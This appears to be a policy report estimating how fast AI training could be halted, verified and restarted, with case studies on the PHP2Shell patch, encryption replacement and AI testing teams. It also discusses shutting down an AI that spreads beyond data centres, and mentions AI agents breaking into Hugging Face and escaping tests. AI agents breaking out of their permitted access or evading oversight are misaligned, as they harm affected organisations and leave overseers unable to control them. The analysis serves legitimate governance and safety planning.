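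A short, reviewable power to halt training seems worth having, provided that courts can correct it quickly. Companies have shown they can miss or explain away early signs, and the people who bear the harm may have no say in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, had no control over OpenAI's tests. Stopping also has public support. Frazier cites a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

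### How long would each halt take?

These estimates assume that the companies obey and that their staff can already stop their own runs.

| Halt | Decision delay | Execution time |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, after a clear alarm | 1 to 6 hours | Under an hour |
| All high-risk training at one company | 6 hours to 8 weeks | About a day |
| All frontier training in the United States | 1 day to 4½ months | 1 to 3 days |

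For a single run, the shorter delay is OpenAI's new target, and the longer one is roughly how long it took on 19 July. The run itself can end within minutes of a checkpoint. OpenAI has not published evidence that it can meet the target in a real emergency, so planners should assume six hours until it does.

The company-wide range is based on the same incident, with one end counted from the alert and the other from late May. The execution time is based on OpenAI shutting down its training service the day after the alert. A company that had never listed its training runs, or that rented chips from several suppliers, could need longer.

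The national range is the least certain, because no country has halted frontier training. It goes from one day, which the June 2026 decision took, to the 135 days the FAA took to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. It assumes that there are about five developers and that officials use existing powers or a law already in force. If Congress had to pass a law first, that would add 69 days if it moved as fast as it did on airport security. The execution time allows one day for all the companies to stop in parallel, and up to two more to serve the orders and settle which runs they cover.

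None of these times includes verifying that the training has stopped. A government could ask for records and send inspectors, but it would need people who understood the systems well enough to tell a halted run from one that had moved to other chips or continued under another name. OpenAI's leaders didn't know in early July what their agents were doing on the company's computers, and an outside inspector would start out knowing less than they did.

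## Check whether AI development could be halted worldwide

An order to halt AI development worldwide would only require companies to stop, and those that obeyed could end their training runs within a few days. But governments would probably agree to a halt only if each could check that its rivals were stopping too. They would need to know where one another's AI chips were and what they were being used for, and nobody has built a system for that. So a worldwide halt looks like an order to stop, but how soon it could start and how long it could last depend on building that system.

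One country could stop by itself much sooner, but it would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone building AI far smarter than humans. The estimate may now be too high. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The real gap is probably wider, because American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

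### What a halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and grades the technology for each. Fifteen face no technological hurdle, twelve need significant work and eight have no working prototype. The paper describes these grades as preliminary, and they do not account for politics. Data centre inspections get the top grade because inspectors can count the chips in person, but a rival government would still have to let them in.

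The paper doesn't estimate how long the missing parts would take, so the times below are rough guesses based on earlier cases. The TSA had a year to replace the staff at airport checkpoints. START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991, nine years after talks began.

| Requirement | What exists today | What is missing | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating existing chips | Sales records, satellite images of large sites | A register of smaller sites that rivals can check | 1 to 3 years |
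| Tracking new chips | A few factories that make nearly all of them | Inspectors at the factories, records of each delivery | 3 to 12 months |
| Monitoring data centres | Ways to count chips and measure their power use | Trained inspectors with access | About a year |
| Limiting training and use | Ways to count a run's operations | Chips that can securely report their own work | Several years |
| Verifying compliance abroad | Precedents from nuclear arms control | An agreement on who may inspect what | 1 to 10 years |

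Companies and researchers already know who owns most AI chips, but they know much less about where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with customs records and intelligence agencies could find many more.

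New chips are easier to track. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main component of nearly all new chips. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore record almost everything that leaves them.

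Inspectors in a data centre would then have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. They could limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while groups of chips answering users' questions barely need to communicate with each other. Slow connections would therefore make large training runs very inefficient without stopping ordinary service, though better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this limit. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of the declared work and compare the results. Scher described research on these methods as early-stage. Chips that report on their own work would need fewer inspectors, but they might belong to a government with the skill to tamper with them.

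Training is much easier to control than use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A halt that begins before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model can leave existing services running. If it begins afterwards, inspectors have to watch even small groups of chips.

Research has to slow down as well, because better methods let a company do more with the chips it is allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying limits on their work. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In his talk, Scher said that checking a research ban was one of the plan's weak points.

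### Shutting down an AI in an emergency

Barnett and colleagues discuss emergency shutdown separately, in an appendix. They consider an AI running out of control in a data centre, or an attacker using an AI for a large cyberattack. Responders would have to find the hardware running the AI, perhaps from its internet address, and keep the AI from spreading to other computers. Cloud providers, banks and online job sites could help by checking that their customers were human. Power grids and stock markets would also need safeguards against failures that spread from one system to another.

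Switching off an AI is fairly simple if it is confined to data centres, but if copies are running on personal computers around the world, the authors don't know whether anyone could shut them all down. They suggest studying desperate measures, such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett later noted that even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

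Shutting down one AI leaves every company free to train another. The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan therefore starts with an emergency response and then sets up worldwide monitoring of chips. It assumes that leaders won't take substantial steps until AI has already done serious harm, so most of the slow work would start when there was least time for it. Governments could avoid this by starting to track chips now.

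### Rival treaty proposals and how to enforce them

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also limit further training of existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

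Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals, three of which also limit training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷, require licences from 10²⁵ upwards, and separately limit how fast a group of chips can work.

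The limit determines how hard the treaty would be to enforce. The times below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 9½ months |
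| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 9½ months | 79 years |

A small hidden site would find it very hard to break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but a company could train with 100,000 chips for most of a year before reaching it, unless another rule stopped it. A limit of 10²⁴ would stop frontier training within hours, but a cheat with 1,000 chips could pass it in a month. MIRI's cap of 16 chips makes sense because 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

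The proposals also differ on what to do about cheats. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and let countries escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. Barnett says extreme cases might require military force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on countries threatening to sabotage each other's dangerous projects. Sabotage doesn't require a treaty, so it might be available sooner, but the threat gives every country a reason to hide its data centres.

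*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the two countries could restrain themselves without trusting each other if each were confident that the other was also constrained. That seems right, but that confidence has to come from inspections or intelligence, which are the slowest part of a halt to set up.

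### What could stop within days

Governments could end chip sales quickly because the companies are few and well known, and the US government already restricts which chips they can sell to China. Production could stop soon afterwards. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making AI chips, partly because rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut down. They think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough.

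But ending chip sales and production would take a long time to have an effect. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a company with enough of them could finish its next model as planned. China also makes some AI chips, and a halt that left its factories running would mainly hurt China's rivals.

Switching off known large data centres would take effect much faster. Their operators can cut the power in a day or so, and foreign inspectors can verify that the chips are off without knowing what they were computing. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end permitted uses, including AI services that businesses and hospitals depend on. Governments would face the same pressure to reopen as they did during the lockdowns. Stopping only training would be easier to sustain but harder to check.

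### Hidden chips and slow negotiations

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program recognised every site above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Governments would have to find sites like these through sales records, informants and inspections, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect there to be less evidence of smaller sites.

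Larger sites are harder, but not impossible, to hide. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, written to accompany a book by MIRI's leaders, uses the Cheyenne Mountain military bunker in Colorado as an example. The bunker's generators could probably power about 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips, which would take roughly one tanker of diesel a day. Powering 200,000 chips would take twenty tankers a day, and somebody would notice the deliveries. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide chips in the sea and whether their heat or noise would give them away. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

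Inspections could narrow this uncertainty, but the United States and China are far from agreeing to them. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

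The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

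The two governments took only about eight weeks to go from planning a dialogue to agreeing on guardrails. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A direct line would help in an emergency, but a government concedes much less by agreeing to one than by letting a rival inspect its data centres.

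### Copies that nobody can recall

A halt could keep developers from releasing new open-weight models, but it couldn't recall those already downloaded. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If every developer stopped today, anyone with a few suitable chips could still run a model roughly as capable as the best public models of early September, or of last spring for cyberattacks.

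This also gives governments a deadline. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, people may be able to download a model with the same ability three to seven months later. Ordering the closed model's developer to stop wouldn't change that date. Governments would also have to stop open-weight developers before they trained an equivalent model.

Stolen copies of a model are harder to count. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves more as checkpoints. A company can delete every copy it knows about, but it cannot prove to a rival country that none are left. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it is far safer never to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

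### What would continue during a halt

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, and Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. This progress affects r, the share of the danger's former growth that continues during a stop.

Suppose a treaty keeps training runs from getting bigger but doesn't restrict research. Suppose also that companies would otherwise have used four times as much computing power each year. With threefold gains from algorithms, progress is twelvefold a year without the treaty and threefold with it. These gains multiply, so r is the ratio of their logarithms:

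r = log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44

With sixtyfold gains from algorithms, r is about 0.75. In the earlier example, the harm was three months away and the response took 18 months to build. The treaty could delay the harm only to about month 7 in the first case and month 4 in the second. For the response to be ready in time, r could be at most one-sixth, which would require holding algorithmic gains to about 1.3-fold a year. Halting large runs would slow research somewhat, because researchers use them to test ideas. But AI models that can do research would speed it up, and they could run on chips the treaty still allowed.

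A much lower limit on training would work better for a while. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, new models could use at most a hundredth of the computing power of a 10²⁶ run. Better algorithms would make up the difference in about four years if their efficiency grew threefold a year, or in 13 months if it grew sixtyfold. Until then, r could be close to zero if the treaty also stopped people from improving existing models. After that, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

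Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of progress. Another jump like that could leave a treaty's limit on computing power far too high, with little warning.

### Would the restart be more dangerous?

If chip production and research continue during a halt, companies could restart with far more computing power and better algorithms than they had when they stopped. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. With algorithms also improving threefold each year, the first large training run after a two-year halt could be 90 times as effective as the last one before it. Nobody would have seen intermediate models or learned from their failures. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that developing advanced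 AI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because less unused computing power would have built up.

The reply is that the same 90-fold gain would have arrived in two years without a halt. A halt doesn't bring it forward, and it gives people two years to work on safety. But they lose the experience of using intermediate models, which matters because some problems, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, are hard to foresee without running the models. Governments could recover much of that experience by raising the limit gradually. If each step made runs three times as effective, with three months between steps, the 90-fold gain would arrive over about a year. Governments could also stop chip production during the halt so that fewer chips accumulated.

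These remedies work only if governments control the restart. Scher and colleagues consider a country that leaves the treaty and races to build superintelligence with the chips it already has. Other countries might have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the safe uses of AI, so Scher and colleagues would keep the chips and rely on verification and enforcement. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that might suddenly collapse.

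### The cases for and against feasibility

If Anyone Builds It makes the strongest practical case that a halt is possible. A few companies control essential steps in making AI chips, and the authors expect a rival would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Frontier training takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city, so governments could find nearly all the important sites. Barnett points to the START arms treaty as evidence that countries that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections.

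The strongest political objection is that the country in second place has little reason to stop while it is behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently behind. They think the United States would have to threaten China's trade to get an agreement. That might get China to negotiate, but it could also make it harder to agree on inspections. Governments would be especially reluctant to open military data centres, and a rival could reasonably suspect that forbidden work was going on at any site closed to inspectors.

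Even the treaty's supporters say the political will doesn't exist yet. They also accept that tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored buildings could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more. People who doubt that superintelligence is close will find this much less persuasive, and they may have to live under the restrictions for decades.

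The technical case is much stronger for a short halt than for a long one. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so it couldn't do so within a three-month halt, and satellites could probably find most larger sites. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government sites probably didn't exist, and building one would normally take longer than three months. If the United States and China agreed on terms beforehand, they could probably carry out and roughly verify a three-month halt to the largest runs with methods they already have. They couldn't do the same for a halt of several years, because better algorithms would make dangerous training possible at sites too small to find.

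## Time the AI emergency responses that have to be built, and choose what to prepare

A three-month halt helps only if people can repair something in that time. An order to an AI company can't end some AI emergencies, because the danger is in other people's software. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, finished a ten-week repair of a dangerous flaw that researchers had found with the help of AI. Replacing the encryption that protects most online communication will take years.

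### Ten weeks to repair PHP

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two related flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. Nobody knew of a working attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions.

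On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began another audit. Twelve days later its researcher Ryan Austin reported a working attack. *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) reports that he had help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day as Austin. The repair then became the foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock.

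The release times below come from EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon on the first attack attempt. The installation figure comes from the security company Wiz's count of exposed machines, in Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the November release.

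| Date | Event | Days since the working attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer sees the first signs | At least 19 months before |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI report the fault | 0 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | 67 |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' reference numbers leak | 70 |
| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases the fixes | 71 |
| 27 October | About half of the affected organisations in Wiz's data are no longer exposed | 77 |
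| 19 November | PHP corrects an incomplete fix and repairs other critical flaws | 100 |

PHP had planned to release the fixes on 22 October but released them early, less than 23 hours after the leak. It could do this only because the repair was almost finished. If the leak had come in August, websites might have gone weeks without a fix.

### Going offline until the fix was ready

Cyber agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that couldn't immediately install the fix for the PHP2Shell vulnerability to consider taking their systems offline (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The websites of the Finnish government and Edinburgh's city council were among those that went down. Banks and airlines in Japan suspended some services.

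The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took many supporting services offline. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that the foundation marked the maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, less than eleven hours after PHP released the fixes. Some services for volunteer developers were likely to take longer. Wikimedia could reopen quickly because it was obvious that services could restart once the fixed version was installed.

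By December people were arguing about whether all this had been necessary, and Irei (2026) put the question to the security industry in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Attackers made millions of attempts within a day of the release, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. A senior German official said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. They were slower partly because the attack needs several requests to reach the same process on a server, and on a busy site other visitors' requests get in the way.

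Some attacks did work. Constantin reports that one security startup built a working attack in less than a day. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes a contest in which a researcher broke into an unpatched server in about 19 hours. Tsai quotes a security company that found signs of a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, that had taken control of 25 servers. Going offline for a few hours was reasonable given what officials knew on 21 October. Staying offline for a week would have been much harder to justify, because by then the evidence pointed to a slower and smaller danger.

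### How far the fix got

A released fix protects only the servers whose owners install it. The hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network, and Deniz secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours. Deniz credits an existing list of which version each server ran, and software that could update the servers automatically. Deniz's post promotes the tool that kept the list, but the explanation is plausible.

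Among organisations that Wiz monitors, the number of exposed and vulnerable machines fell by about 67 percent in under a week. The number of organisations with at least one such machine fell by only about 48 percent, because an organisation counts until it has dealt with all of them. Some owners will have switched machines off or blocked outside access instead of repairing them. Organisations that Wiz monitors may also respond faster than most.

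Many owners had no ready-made fix to install. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) reports a scan from the day before the release that found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79 percent of those that revealed their version ran one that PHP no longer supported. PHP published repairs to the source code of three old versions, but owners or their suppliers still had to turn these into working software. On 28 October at least 2.65 million servers still advertised one of those versions, according to Blanco. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because careful owners tend to hide the version number and some suppliers repair old versions without changing the number.

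Installation also depended on very few people. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, turns PHP's source code into packages that administrators can install across large numbers of servers. He told The Atlantic that installation would have taken longer without him.

Two days after PHP released the first repair in October, researchers published another serious flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that it was still waiting for a fix on 19 November. AI makes such flaws easier to find, but at PHP a person still works on every repair. A planner should therefore expect a series of repairs and keep some staff free for the second one.

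### Why encryption takes years to replace

Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the most common methods of exchanging secret keys and signing data. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in December 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Its draft timetable of November 2024, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, would discourage some widely used older methods after 2030 and forbid the vulnerable ones after 2035. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set similar dates, advising organisations to find everything they need to replace by 2028, move their most important systems to the new methods by 2031 and finish by 2035.

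The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 US officials urged a faster switch from the encryption now in use because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials can bring a deadline forward in a day, but that doesn't shorten the work by the same amount.

Replacing an encryption method is slow mainly because encryption is inside almost everything, and many organisations don't know where they use it. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one. Suppliers have to build and certify new products before customers can install them. Payment terminals, industrial controls and satellites may contain chips that nobody can update, so their owners can't switch until they replace the equipment.

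The parts that a few companies control have moved much faster. The network company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that most of the human web traffic it handled already used quantum-resistant key exchange. Browser makers had switched it on through ordinary updates, and users didn't have to do anything.

No stop order can give organisations much more time to replace their encryption. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption exists, and taking the original system offline doesn't protect the copy. Organisations whose data must stay secret for decades therefore needed to start replacing their encryption before anyone could break it.

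### Testers and secure weights

A government can build a small AI testing team in about a year. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, according to the taskforce's early progress reports. By May 2024 its successor, the AI Safety Institute, had more than 30 technical staff. That was quick for a government, but the taskforce had a £100 million budget and the prime minister's support. One case also doesn't show how long a team of 30 would need to grow to 300. Those 30 people would have to recruit and train the newcomers while continuing to test models.

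Securing a model's weights against a determined state probably takes longer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, the highest meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching this level would require much more investment over several years, including developing new hardware, but "several years" is too vague to put into a timetable.

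A company that feared an imminent theft could encrypt the weights and disconnect the machines that hold them, as OpenAI did with a research model after the Hugging Face breach. This cruder measure could be in place within a day, but nobody could use the model again until the company had the better security.

### Eight options compared

The times below leave out the effect lag. Where a range is wide, the evidence includes both a quick decision and a slow one.

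| Option | Decision delay | Execution time | What must exist first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model | 1 day to 2 weeks or more | Under 5 hours | Legal power; a developer that controls all access | Good, but one case with a company that obeyed |
| End one company's high-risk training | 6 hours to 8 weeks | About a day | A list of runs; a way to block restarts | Fair: mostly one company's own account |
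| Halt frontier training nationally | 1 day to 4½ months | 1 to 3 days | Legal power; a list of developers | Weak: nobody has done it |
| Halt it worldwide | 1 to 10 years, if governments must first agree on inspections | A few days to stop, 1 to 3 years to locate existing chips | An agreement; inspectors; chip records | Very weak: guesses from arms control |
| Retrain a safeguard | About a day | Up to 18 days, including negotiations | An example of the attack; testers | Fair: one case, against one technique |
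| Patch software | Under a day to 19 months or more | About 10 weeks to write, then a week to reach about half of organisations | Maintainers; packagers; lists of affected machines | Good for the PHP dates, fair for installation |
| Replace encryption | 22 years, from 1994 to 2016 | About 9 more years | Certified products; a list of where encryption is used | Fair: official targets, which organisations may miss |
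| Enlarge government testing | Unclear, because the need grew gradually | About a year for the first 30 staff | Money; competitive pay; access to models | Weak: one case |

### One week, three months or two years

With a week's warning, officials could suspend a model with more than five days to spare if they decided as quickly as they did in June 2026. If they took two weeks to decide, they would miss the deadline, even though switching the model off takes only hours. A company could stop its own training in time if someone recognised the alarm promptly. A national halt would be possible within the week only if a law were already in force and the decision took no more than about four days. For a software flaw, a week is enough to take systems offline or install an existing fix, but not to write a new fix like PHP's.

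Briefly suspending a model can allow time for a quick repair. Suppose the danger is a week away and officials decide to act after a day. If retraining a safeguard takes 18 days, it will be ready on day 19, twelve days too late. If suspending the model stops the danger completely, keeping it off for those twelve days covers the gap, though it is safer to leave it off until the safeguard passes its tests. This doesn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

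Three months is long enough to suspend a model, stop one company's training or retrain a safeguard, even at the slowest decision times in the table. It is barely long enough for a repair like PHP's, because writing the fix and getting it to about half of the affected organisations took 77 days, which leaves two weeks to decide. A national halt would come more than six weeks too late if officials took as long as the FAA did over the 737 MAX.

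With two years' warning, there is also time to build a larger testing team, provided that hiring starts within the first year. Governments might locate most of the chips they would need to monitor, and a worldwide halt becomes possible if they reach an agreement unusually quickly. Replacing encryption would still take too long. Two years from now is December 2028, around when British organisations are supposed to have finished identifying what they need to replace. They could protect their most sensitive systems first, but only if they knew which those were. Securing model weights against a capable state would probably take more than two years too.

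Preparation should start with the work that a halt can't provide extra time for, above all replacing encryption. Preparing testers should come next, because every halt is likely to require them before the restart.

### What to prepare for a fast stop

The cheapest preparation is deciding in advance who may order a halt. A company can let the engineer on duty stop any training run without asking permission, and a government can give a named official and a deputy the legal power to order a short halt. Passing a law to grant that power may be politically difficult, but neither measure needs many new staff.

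Next, a government needs a list of phone numbers for every frontier developer and every company that rents them chips, each answered at any hour by someone with the power to stop a run. Each entry needs a second person, so that the response doesn't depend on one individual, as PHP's packages depended on one volunteer. The companies need a current list of their own runs, the chips each run uses and the places where its checkpoints are stored. Deniz's list of servers served the same purpose on a much smaller scale. Lists like these go out of date within months, so someone has to be responsible for updating them.

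Agreeing on triggers in advance shortens the decision, as it does in stock markets. The triggers should also cover a warning that becomes public too early. The PHP team and its partners had settled on a date and then had to change it in a day. If instructions for bypassing an AI model's critical safeguard leak, for example, the plan might be for the developer to suspend the affected feature while testers check whether the method works.

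A rehearsal should stop a real run, because a discussion around a table won't reveal that a program restarts the job automatically or that nobody has the right password. If a chip-hour again costs $3, idling 100,000 chips for two hours costs $600,000. Four rehearsals a year would cost $2.4 million, less than a thousandth of the $2.6 billion it costs to run those chips all year. The engineers' time and the delay to the run would add to the cost, but a company can reduce both by rehearsing just after a checkpoint or during planned repairs.

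The order itself should include the restart condition, naming the test that the company must pass, the people who will run it and the date by which they must answer. Officials can draft most of this in advance for the most likely emergencies, such as a bypassed safeguard, stolen weights or an agent that has escaped its test. They will get some details wrong, but correcting a draft takes less time than negotiating from nothing while the model is off, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June.

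### When stopping is too easy

All of this would also make a stop easier to misuse. A government could use one against a company it dislikes, or to look decisive after a frightening headline. Repeated false alarms would make companies slower to obey. If many website owners conclude that they went offline in October for nothing, some will ignore the next warning.

Outsiders might abuse a fast stop too. A forged warning could take a competitor's service offline, and an attacker who took over a company's shutdown tool could cut off its customers. The tool should be able to end a run or block access, but not read or copy the weights. The company should confirm any order from outside through a second channel, which adds minutes.

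The best protection is probably to let one official halt a run for, say, three days and to require a judge's approval for anything longer. The official would publish the reason unless that would help attackers. A mistaken three-day halt of 100,000 chips would cost up to about $22 million. Officials shouldn't impose that casually, but a company training frontier models could survive it.
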